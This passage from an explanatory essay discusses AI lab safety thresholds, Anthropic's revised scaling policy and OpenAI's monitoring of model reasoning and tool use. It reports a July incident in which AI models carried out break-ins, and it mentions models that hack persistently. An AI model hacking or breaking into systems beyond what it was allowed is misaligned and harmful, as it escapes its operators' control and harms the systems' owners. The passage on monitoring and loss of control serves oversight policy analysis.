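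A model could meet either condition without the other. A brilliant adviser might halve the time a research team needs for each experiment, yet be unable to do anybody's job. Conversely, a model might be able to replace a junior researcher but be so expensive to run that progress hardly changed. Anthropic turned the two conditions into separate thresholds in March 2025.

The employee condition makes sense as a warning sign of lasting loss of control. A model that can do a junior researcher's whole job probably has considerable long-horizon agency, and a company that uses it widely will have fewer people who know what its systems are doing. But the condition would be met too late to warn of break-ins like the one in July, because models that don't meet it have already carried them out.

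Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around plans for safety work and regular risk reports. According to Semafor, it also dropped its earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy now includes separate recommendations for what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low.

OpenAI's response to the July incident applies whether or not a model could hold a job. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors all other tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task can't be done.

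This rule is based on what a model is allowed to access, so it would apply to a model that hacks persistently but is hopeless at office work. It would not apply to the benefits office, whose model has no tools and does nothing that anybody would call misaligned. In that case, the useful test would be for managers to switch the model off for a week and see whether the staff can still decide the claims.
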